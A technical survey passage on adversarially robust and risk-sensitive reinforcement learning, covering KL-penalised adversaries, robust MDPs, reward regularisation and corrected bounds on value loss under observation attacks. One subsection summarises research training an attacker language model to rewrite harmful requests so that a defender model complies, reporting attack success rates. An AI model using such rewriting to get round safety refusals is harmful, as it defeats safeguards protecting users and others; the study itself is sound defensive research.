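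The penalty also gives up the guarantee for every point in a ball. Since $V_\tau \ge V_{\text{hard}}$, the soft value can be high while the hard value is very low, and the upper bounds derived above are often too loose to rule this out. In experiments by Nakanishi and colleagues, Hopper agents trained against a soft adversary at $\tau = 4$ had a median return of 3,160 under an attack of the same strength but 568 under the strongest sampled attack. Agents trained to keep their actions similar under perturbation scored 2,626 and 1,416, respectively. Nakanishi and colleagues consider SofA unsuitable for image-sized observations under deliberate attack, since sampling may never find the worst case, but recommend it for engineering problems in which noise roughly follows a known distribution.

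The soft adversary's choices all lie within the support of $p$, so the value under it is an upper bound on the hard worst case. A divergence can support a guarantee if the set it defines contains the hard-limited adversary's options instead. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) starts from a hard perturbation budget and constructs a divergence ball large enough to contain every distribution that the hard-limited adversary could cause. Any lower bound on the value over this ball therefore also holds for the hard-limited adversary.

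This requires observations that are already noisy. If the adversary can place all its probability on one point of a continuous space, the KL divergence from any density is infinite, so no finite KL ball contains that choice. If the adversary instead shifts Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\delta$, the divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is finite. To keep the divergence manageable over a whole trajectory, the paper assumes that the adversary perturbs only the initial state. This perturbation affects later observations and actions, but the certificate does not cover an adversary that intervenes again at each step, as in an SA-MDP.

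## Penalised adversaries that change dynamics, rewards or prompts

An adversary can also leave the agent's observations alone and interfere with the environment. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study an adversary that replaces the transition probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ with others, $\hat P$, and incurs a penalty $D$ for the difference. The designer solves

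$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat P}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma D\big(\hat P_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

If $D$ is zero inside some set of models and infinite outside it, the problem is the ordinary robust MDP with a hard limit. A finite penalty suits a designer who has a best guess at the dynamics but no definite set of alternatives.

With $D = \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the closed form for the KL adversary applies again, with next states in place of false observations and $P$ in place of the prior:

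$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - \gamma\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[e^{-V^\pi(s')/\tau}\big].$$

### The same problem as risk aversion

This formula contains no adversary, so an agent that trusted $P$ completely but disliked variable outcomes could also use it. Zhang, Hu and Li show that the adversarial and risk-averse interpretations are equivalent for a much wider class of penalties than KL.

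A convex risk measure $\sigma$ assigns a number to an uncertain payoff $V$, with higher numbers for worse prospects. It never rises when every payoff rises, it falls by $m$ when every payoff gains a sure $m$, and the risk of a blend of two payoffs is at most the same blend of their risks. A classical duality theorem states that every such measure on a finite set has the form

$$\sigma(V) = \max_{\hat P}\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V] - D(\hat P)\big)$$

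for some penalty $D$. Reversing the sign turns this into the minimum of expected value plus penalty, which is the soft adversary's problem at a single step. Zhang, Hu and Li define a risk-sensitive MDP by

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)-\gamma\,\sigma(P_{s,a},V^\pi)\big]$$

and prove that its values equal those of the soft robust MDP with the matching penalty, both for each fixed policy and at the optimum. The KL penalty gives the entropic risk measure, $\sigma(P,V)=\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-V/\tau}]$. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) attributes this link to the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula.

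Suppose one action leads to a next state worth 2 for certain, and another leads to a state worth 12 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has a mean of 6. At $\tau=5$ its soft value is 3.03, so the agent still gambles, but at $\tau=1$ it is 0.69 and the agent takes the certain 2. This change can be interpreted as greater risk aversion, or as the agent expecting an adversary to shift more probability to the state worth 0.

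This definition averages over the agent's random actions and applies the risk measure only to the next state. The older Markov risk measure differs when the policy is random, and its matching robust problem has an uncertainty set that changes with the policy. Under the newer definition, the penalty does not depend on the policy, as in a standard robust MDP.

Under a KL penalty, the adversary can only reweight next states that already have positive probability under $P$, so it cannot change deterministic dynamics. The car on the narrow road always moves exactly as steered, so its policy of steering inward with probability 0.9 keeps its value of 9 at every temperature, however wrong the model of the steering might be. A designer who trains in a deterministic simulator has to add noise to the dynamics or use a different penalty before this method offers any protection.

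### Gradients and data

For a differentiable policy and risk measure, Zhang, Hu and Li prove a policy-gradient theorem that looks almost like the standard one:

$$\nabla_\theta V^\theta(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\hat P^\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tQ^\theta(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The expectation runs over trajectories from the worst-case dynamics $\hat P^\theta$ instead of the original ones. They then prove that gradient ascent reaches the global optimum, provided the state and action sets are finite, the policy is a table of probabilities and the gradients are exact. Every state must also have a positive discounted visiting frequency under every policy and its worst-case dynamics, with $1/M$ as a lower limit on that frequency. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum then takes at most about

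$$\frac{16\,|A|\,M^4}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

updates. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a uniform start over ten states, $M$ can be set to 100, and the formula gives $3\times10^{13}$ updates for $\epsilon=1$. The theorem is useful because it rules out bad local optima, which the Markov risk measure can have. It does not predict running time. The same proof gives $M^2$ for ordinary MDPs, and the paper leaves open whether the extra factor is real.

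Estimating this gradient from data is difficult because an agent that collects experience under $P$ never sees trajectories from $\hat P^\theta$. Zhang, Hu and Li therefore turn to a different method for the KL case, which learns from a fixed dataset. The logarithm of an expectation is awkward to estimate from samples, as it was for the sampled observation adversary. Their algorithm, robust fitted-Z iteration, instead learns the quantity inside the logarithm,

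$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[e^{-\max_{a'}Q(s',a')/\tau}\big],$$

by ordinary least-squares regression, and takes the logarithm afterwards to recover $Q$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed for error $\epsilon$ is of order

$$C^2\big(\tau e^{1/(\tau(1-\gamma))}\big)^2\,\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate functions for $Z$. These functions must stay within fixed positive limits, and the set must be rich enough to represent each update. The constant $C$ measures coverage. No state–action pair may be more than $C$ times as likely under any policy, combined with any dynamics in a KL neighbourhood of $P$, as it is in the dataset. This is a strong requirement for data collected only under the original dynamics.

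The squared factor in this formula depends strongly on the temperature $\tau$. At $\gamma=0.9$, it has a minimum of about 740 at $\tau=10$ and rises to nearly 500 million at $\tau=1$. Approaching a hard limit by lowering $\tau$ may therefore require a very large amount of data. Zhang, Hu and Li do not know whether the exponential is an artefact of their proof, but they cite results in similar settings that suggest it is unavoidable.

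### A budget or a price for model error

Control theorists found the link between risk and robustness long before it reached reinforcement learning. Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981 showed that a risk-sensitive controller for linear systems also solves a penalised game against nature. Economists took up the idea to describe people who make decisions with a model they do not fully trust. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, compare two versions of the game. Let $U(\pi,q)$ be the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under model $q$, and $R(q)$ the discounted relative entropy (a KL divergence accumulated over time) of $q$ from the trusted model:

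$$K(\eta)=\max_\pi\min_{q:\,R(q)\le\eta}U(\pi,q),\qquad V(\theta)=\max_\pi\min_q\big[U(\pi,q)+\theta R(q)\big].$$

The constraint game on the left limits nature's model error to at most $\eta$. The penalty game on the right instead penalises model error with weight $\theta$, which has the same role as $\tau$.

If the constraint game with entropy limit $\eta$ has a solution, some penalty weight $\theta$ gives the same policy and the same worst-case model in the penalty game. The values of the constraint game, $K$, and the penalty game, $V$, then satisfy $K(\eta)=\max_\theta[V(\theta)-\theta\eta]$. Conversely, Hansen and colleagues prove that the policy for a given $\theta$ also solves the constraint game, with $\eta$ set to the relative entropy of the worst-case model, if the order of maximising and minimising makes no difference in the penalty game.

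Penalising the adversary can lead the agent to the wrong choice, as in a one-off decision between a sure 2 and a coin toss for 12 or 0, where the adversary sees the choice and then biases the coin. With a penalty of 5 per unit of KL divergence, the adversary cuts the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.083, a KL divergence of 0.41. The gamble's penalised value is 3.03, so the agent gambles. If a KL budget of 0.41 replaces the penalty, the adversary biases the coin exactly as before, but the gamble is worth only 1.0 and the agent takes the sure 2. The agent's choice changes because the penalised value adds the adversary's penalty of 2.03 to the agent's expected reward.

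The order of play matters in this example. If nature had to load the coin first, the penalised value would be 3.21 instead of 3.03. The difference disappears if the agent can randomise and nature sees the odds but not the outcome. The agent then gambles with probability 0.67, and nature uses a KL divergence of 0.24. With a KL budget of 0.24, the gamble and the sure payment are both worth 2, so the same mixture is also optimal in the constraint game.

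When one budget covers the whole trajectory, the damage the adversary can still do from a given state depends on how much of the budget it has already used, so the state alone no longer determines the worst-case value. Hansen and colleagues restore a Bellman equation by adding a variable they call continuation entropy, the amount of model error left to allocate across future states. A per-step penalty doesn't require tracking past distortions, because a given distortion incurs the same penalty whatever happened earlier. A separate hard budget at each step doesn't require it either, but it prevents the adversary from saving unused budget for critical states.

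This makes the penalty coefficient easier to compute with and the budget easier to interpret. A designer can solve the penalised problem for several coefficients, find the entropy that the worst-case model uses at each, and choose the coefficient whose entropy looks plausible. The match between coefficient and budget holds for a particular starting state, so the same budget may correspond to a different coefficient from another starting state.

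### Uncertain rewards as a regulariser

When the rewards are uncertain and the dynamics are known, there may be no inner problem to solve. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that the worst-case value over a set of rewards equals the ordinary value minus a regulariser that depends only on the policy.

Take the Euclidean norm. In each state the adversary adds an error $e(a)$ to the reward of each action, subject to $\|e\|_2\le\alpha$. The expected error is $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)e(a)$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its minimum is $-\alpha\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$, which the adversary reaches by making $e$ point directly against the policy's probabilities. The worst-case Bellman equation is therefore

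$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]-\alpha\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2.$$

The norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for an even split between two actions, so spreading probability reduces the loss. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.9, both lead back to the same state, and $\alpha=0.2$. Always taking the better action guarantees a reward of 0.80 per step, while taking it 69% of the time guarantees 0.818, the most any policy can guarantee.

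Randomising helps because the adversary fixes the whole error vector before the agent draws its action. If each reward could independently be wrong by up to $\alpha$, every policy would lose exactly $\alpha$ and randomising would not help. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) similarly distinguishes, for uncertain transitions, a nature that reacts to the agent's action from a weaker one that must commit beforehand.

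Entropy bonuses, which many algorithms use to keep policies random, also correspond to uncertain rewards. Derman and colleagues derive them from reward sets that change with the policy, but a fixed set also yields them, because the entropy of $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ is the smallest value of $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)e(a)$ over all reward errors $e$ with $\sum_a e^{-e(a)}\le1$.

Uncertain transitions add a second term, $\alpha_P\gamma\|V\|_2\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$, where $\alpha_P$ is the radius of a norm ball around the transition probabilities. This term depends on the value function as well as the policy, hence the name "twice regularised". The convergence guarantee requires the radius to be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$ (about 0.011 for 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$) and to satisfy a further condition on the original dynamics. The ball also contains perturbed "probabilities" that do not sum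 to 1, so adding the same constant to every value changes the penalty. This would not happen if the perturbed probabilities had to sum to 1.

The regulariser speeds up policy evaluation, which took 0.02 seconds on a 5-by-5 grid, compared with 54.8 seconds when a solver handled the inner minimisation at every update. For reward errors, the policy gradient needs only trajectories from the original environment, since changing a reward does not change the dynamics. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to Q-learning and neural networks.

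### Language models that rewrite prompts

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to attack and another to defend. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender, which sees only the rewritten version, should deflect harmful requests and help with the rest. Each model has its own reward and KL penalty, with weight 0.1, for departing from a fixed reference model. The attacker's reference model serves as the prior and keeps its prompts close to readable text. The rewards are not exact opposites, because an attacker rewarded simply for bad answers could succeed by provoking gibberish. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, training cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 31.6% to 4.7%, and the rates for three adaptive attacks from 45–62% to 7–25%. General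 knowledge scores did not change, but compliance with harmless requests phrased like attacks fell from 100% to 94.4%, and for a Llama model from 98.8% to 69.9%. Updating the attacker during training helped. On one benchmark, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.6% when the attacker did not learn to attack better. The defence was weakest against the adaptive attack that uses unreadable text, which the attacker's penalty discourages. On Qwen, this attack succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single model for both roles.

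### What carries over to perturbed observations

For a fixed policy, most of this theory also applies to perturbed observations. The soft worst-case value is then an entropic risk measure applied to the observation noise, so a policy does well against the soft adversary when its value varies little with that noise. The relation between the adversary's penalty weights and budgets also holds. Sampling is even easier than for perturbed dynamics, because the designer can reproduce the worst case by feeding the agent altered observations, without changing the environment.

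The results about finding the best policy do not transfer to perturbed observations. In a robust MDP the agent sees the true state, so it can choose the best action for each state separately. The optimal Bellman equation, the guarantee of global convergence and fitted-Z iteration all depend on this. Zhang, Hu and Li also prove that some deterministic policy is optimal in a robust MDP, but there may not be one when observations are perturbed. For example, the car's best worst-case policy is to steer at random.

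One can rewrite an observation attack as a change in dynamics, using the probabilities $\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)$ from the adversary's own MDP. But those probabilities depend on the policy, so the set of possible changes shifts as the agent learns, and the equivalence theorem assumes a penalty that does not depend on the policy. Derman and colleagues' regulariser fails for a related reason, because it uses the action probabilities in one state at a time, while the harm from a false observation depends on how the policy behaves at neighbouring observations.

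Robust planning can be hard even when the agent observes the true state. Ou and Bi explain that it takes polynomial time when the adversary's options in each state don't depend on its choices in other states, a condition called rectangularity, but is NP-hard in general without it. The perturbation sets $B(s)$ are also independent across states, but this simplifies the adversary's problem, not the agent's.

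## Bounds on the gap between unperturbed and worst-case value

An upper bound on the value gap is easier to obtain than the exact worst-case value, because the adversary can lower the value only by changing the agent's actions. For a given change in action probabilities, the largest possible fall in value depends on the discount factor. Most known bounds follow from one exact identity.

### An exact expression for the gap

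A policy that acts on a false observation $\nu(s)$ in true state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$ instead of $\pi(a\mid s)$, so it behaves like an ordinary policy with different action probabilities. The value gap is therefore the difference between the values of two policies in the same MDP, which the performance-difference identity (Kakade and Langford, 2002) expresses exactly.

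The identity uses two new quantities. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in state $s$. The discounted state distribution

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi,s_0)$$

gives the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each state, with less weight on later steps. For any two policies,

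$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. Along a trajectory of $\pi'$, the advantage at step $t$ equals on average $R_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. When these terms are multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and summed, each value after $V^\pi(s_0)$ appears with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels, except for a remainder at the end that shrinks to zero. The sum is therefore the return of $\pi'$ minus $V^\pi(s_0)$.

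Since the advantages average to zero under $\pi$ itself, the sum can also be written with action values and the difference between the two policies, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022). Taking the perturbed policy $\pi\circ\nu$ as $\pi'$ and reversing the sign gives the value gap:

$$V^\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi\circ\nu}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\nu(s))\big)Q^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

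Exchanging the two policies gives a second expression for the same gap, with $d^\pi$ in place of $d^{\pi\circ\nu}$ and $Q_{\pi\circ\nu}$ in place of $Q^\pi$. The first expression averages over the states the agent visits under attack and uses unperturbed action values. The second averages over the states it visits without an attack and uses action values computed as if the attack continues.

For the car that steers inward with probability 0.9, the swapping adversary moves a probability of 0.8 from an action worth 9.1 to one worth 8.1. The loss is 0.8 per step, and dividing by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives the gap of 8.

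### From the identity to a bound

Let $D(s)$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distribution in state $s$ and its action distribution at any observation in $B(s)$. Let $D$ be the largest $D(s)$ over all states. When the adversary changes the observation, some actions gain probability and others lose the same amount, at most $D(s)$ in total. The most harmful such change moves all of that probability from the best action to the worst. The sum over actions in the identity is therefore at most $D(s)$ times the span of $Q^\pi(s,\cdot)$, the difference between its largest and smallest values. This gives

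$$V^\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\ \le\ \frac{D\cdot\max_s\mathrm{span}\,Q^\pi(s,\cdot)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, every action value lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The span is then at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and

$$V^\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the adversary can induce a mistake at every step, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The other arises because a single mistake may reduce the reward from $R_{\max}$ to $-R_{\max}$ at that step and every later one.

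Many tasks have only the first factor. When the car steers the wrong way, it loses a reward of 1, but its new position has the same value as the one it would have reached, so the span of $Q$ is 1. The bound using the span is 8, which equals the actual gap, while the bound using $R_{\max}=1$ is 160. Adding a constant to all rewards does not change the gap, so half the difference between the largest and smallest reward can replace $R_{\max}$. This lowers the second bound to 80, still ten times too high. However, the span bound requires the action values, which for a neural network are only estimates.

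These bounds account for which actions the adversary causes only if they include the action values. If two actions are equally good, an adversary that makes the agent switch between them does no harm, yet $D$ can be as large as 1.

### The published theorem and its corrected constant

In full, the 2020 bound of Zhang and colleagues for the worst adversary $\nu^*$ is

$$\max_s\big\{V^\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big\}\ \le\ 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

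The constant is slightly too small. Andam and colleagues found the error in 2026 and corrected the constant to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which agrees with the derivation above.

The error arose in applying a general theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which compares the returns of any two policies. Write $r_\pi(s)$ for the expected immediate reward in state $s$ when the agent sees the true state, and $r_\nu(s)$ for the reward when it sees the false one. The gap then splits into two parts:

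$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[r_\pi(s)-r_\nu(s)\big]\;+\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[r_\nu(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi\circ\nu}}[r_\nu(s)]\Big).$$

The first part is the immediate loss from worse actions in the usual states. It is at most $2R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)$. The second part is the loss from ending up in worse states. Achiam and colleagues show that the two state distributions differ by at most $2\gamma D/(1-\gamma)$ in summed absolute difference, so this part is at most $2\gamma R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding the two gives

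$$2R_{\max}D\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]=\frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues left out the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first part, which amounts to counting the immediate loss at one step instead of at every step.

A small example confirms that the original bound can fail. In a good state, the right action pays $+1$ and keeps the agent there. The wrong action pays $-1$ and leads to a failed state that pays $-1$ at every step forever, whatever the agent does. On a true observation of the good state the policy always acts correctly, but if the adversary shows it the failed state instead, it chooses the wrong action with probability 0.01. With $\gamma=0.5$, the unperturbed value of the good state is 2 and that of the failed state is $-2$. Under attack, the value of the good state satisfies

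$$V = 0.99\,(1+0.5V)+0.01\,(-1-1),$$

so $V=1.9208$ and the gap is 0.0792. The published bound is $2\times3\times0.01=0.060$, which is below the true gap. The corrected bound is $2\times4\times0.01=0.080$.

The original proof undercounts the immediate loss. This loss is 0.02 at each step, or 0.04 over the discounted horizon, but the published bound includes only 0.02 for it. The remaining 0.0392 of the gap comes from time spent in the failed state, for which both versions of the bound include 0.04.

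With a general error probability $\delta$, the gap in this example is

$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

As the error probability $\delta$ approaches zero, the ratio of the value gap in the example to the corrected bound approaches 1, so no smaller constant would be valid for all problems. The published constant is $(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma$ times the corrected one. This is 75% at $\gamma=0.5$, where the discrepancy is greatest, and 99% at $\gamma=0.99$. In the example, the published bound fails for every $\delta$ below one third at $\gamma=0.5$, but only for $\delta$ below about one in ten thousand at $\gamma=0.99$. Andam and colleagues call the mistake minor. It does not affect the main conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, that a policy whose actions change little under perturbation has a small value gap.

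### When the bound is informative

Every value lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no gap can exceed $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, however sensitive the policy is. The corrected bound improves on this limit only if

$$\frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)^2}<\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D<1-\gamma.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice in robot control, the action distribution may change by at most 1% in total variation in any state. At $\gamma=0.999$ the limit is 0.1%.

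A 1% limit is strict. If a policy draws a one-dimensional action from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a false observation shifts the mean by $d$, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For small shifts this is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$, so the limit holds only if the adversary cannot move the mean action by more than one fortieth of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues give a formula twice as large for small shifts, because that part of their paper omits the one half from the definition of total variation. The bound is still valid with their formula, but looser.

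The bound is never informative for deterministic policies, because their total variation distance is 1 wherever the adversary can change the action even slightly. Zhang and colleagues handle such policies by adding Gaussian noise to their actions.

Part of the trouble is that the bound adds up the cost of mistakes as if each could ruin the rest of the trajectory, even after an earlier mistake has already done so. Counting only the first mistake avoids this. Imagine two copies of the agent, one with true observations and one under attack, that use the same random numbers and so take the same action as often as possible. While they are together, they separate with probability at most $D$ at each step. After that, the attacked copy can fall behind by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted to the time of separation. Summing over possible times gives

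$$V^\pi-V_{\pi\circ\nu}\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(1-D)^tD=\frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma D)}.$$

This bound is never larger than the general limit, and it is exact in the example with the failed state. But it helps little in practice, because at $\gamma=0.99$ it is already half the general limit when $D=0.01$ and 84% of it when $D=0.05$. An agent with a 5% chance of irreversible failure at every step does lose most of its value, so a better proof alone cannot make the bound smaller. That requires information about the task, above all whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

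### Averages over states and KL divergence

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues uses the state in which the policy is most sensitive, and a single such state can make the bound useless even if the agent almost never goes there. Andam and colleagues replace the maximum over states with an average:

$$V^\pi(s_0)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s_0)\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

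The paper's proof uses the theorem of Achiam and colleagues, but the result also follows directly from the second expression for the gap, since $Q_{\pi\circ\nu}$ has a span of at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose an adversary can change the action completely, but only in states that make up 0.1% of the agent's discounted time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound that uses the maximum is 20,000, while the bound that uses the average is 20, a tenth of the largest possible gap.

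The average runs over the states that the agent visits without an attack. It can leave out states that only an attacked agent reaches, because the adversary must first change an action in a state that the average covers, and the bound already assumes that the agent may lose all reward from that moment on. A designer can therefore estimate the average by running the agent normally and measuring its sensitivity along the way. However, a short run may miss rare, sensitive states, and the result applies only to the starting states used in the run.

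If the data come from an earlier policy $\pi_k$ instead of $\pi$, Andam and colleagues add a term for the difference between the two:

$$\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_k)[s]\big].$$

The expectation of $D(s)$ then runs over $d^{\pi_k}$ too. This matters during training, when the policy keeps changing.

Training methods usually work with KL divergence instead, using the square-root inequality between the two (Pinsker's inequality) in each state. Achiam and colleagues then use Jensen's inequality to move the average inside the square root:

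$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D_{\mathrm{TV}}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\Big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]}.$$

Both steps make the bound looser. For Gaussian policies with equal variances and a small shift in the mean, Pinsker's inequality increases the bound by a factor of about 1.25. For a nearly deterministic policy, the increase can be much larger. In the example with the failed state, the KL divergence between the true-observation and false-observation distributions is 0.01005 when the true-observation distribution comes first. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper limit of 0.071 on the total variation distance, which is actually 0.01, so the bound rises from 0.080 to 0.57. With the distributions in the opposite order, the KL divergence is infinite.

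Jensen's inequality loosens the bound most when the sensitivity is concentrated in a few states. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.02 in 1% of the states visited and zero elsewhere. Pinsker's inequality alone limits the average total variation to 0.001, but applying Jensen's inequality raises this limit to 0.01. At $\gamma=0.99$, that tenfold increase is enough to make an informative bound on the value gap vacuous.

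### Distances between observations

A designer usually knows how far a sensor reading may be off, but not how far that error will shift the action distribution. A smoothness assumption on the policy makes it possible to bound the shift in terms of the error. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, consider a Gaussian policy with constant variance whose mean comes from an $L$-Lipschitz network, meaning that the means for two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. They bound the gap by a constant $\zeta$ times the largest distance between a true observation and a perturbed one.

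They describe $\zeta$ as independent of the policy, but it has to depend on the policy's smoothness and randomness. Combining the corrected bound with the Gaussian formula gives

$$V^\pi-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|s-\hat s\|_2,$$

where the $\pi$ under the root is the number. For the one-legged robot Hopper, with 11 coordinates and a budget of 0.075 in each, the farthest permitted observation is 0.25 away. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is informative only if $L$ is below about $0.1\sigma$. A network that smooth could hardly react to its observations.

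Adding noise to the observations can limit the adversary's effect on the actions even if the network is not smooth. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies policies that act on observations with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the adversary shifts its mean by $d$, the total variation distance between the action distributions is at most that between the noise distributions, $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$, for any network. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma$ must still be about forty times $d$ for the general bound on the value to be non-trivial.

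Luu and colleagues instead transform the observations before the policy sees them. Their version of the inequality compares $f_1(s)$ with $f_2(\hat s)$, where $f_1$ transforms the true observation and $f_2$ transforms the perturbed one. They use the same transformation for both, which rounds each coordinate to the nearest of a small number of learned values. If a true reading and all its permitted perturbations round to the same value, the adversary has no effect on that coordinate.

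The inequality gives weaker support for this than it appears to. A reading close to the boundary between two rounded values can jump to the neighbouring one, and the jump may be much larger than the original perturbation. Since the bound takes the maximum over states, a single such reading is enough to make it worse than it would be without rounding. Using an average instead of the maximum does not necessarily help. If readings are spread evenly and the rounded values are a distance $w$ apart, then a fraction $2\varepsilon/w$ of readings lie within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, and each can jump by $w$, so the average worst-case distance is $2\varepsilon$, twice what it was without rounding. Rounding reduces the average only if readings cluster away from the boundaries, which is more likely when the rounded values are learned from the data, as in the method of Luu and colleagues. The left-hand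 side of their inequality also changes, because it starts from the value of a policy that sees rounded observations. Coarse rounding can lower that value even without an adversary.

### Bounds with an advantage term

Andam and colleagues derive two further bounds in order to explain why certain training penalties work well together. The first uses the advantages of the unperturbed policy, with $A_{\max}$ for the largest of them in absolute value:

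$$V^\pi-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi\circ\nu^*}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

The first term estimates the gap as if the agent still visited its usual states but chose its actions under attack. The second term allows for the change in the states it visits.

This bound is tighter when single actions matter little compared with the size of the rewards. The first term is at most $2A_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[D(s)]/(1-\gamma)$, so the whole right-hand side is at most

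$$\frac{2A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[D(s)].$$

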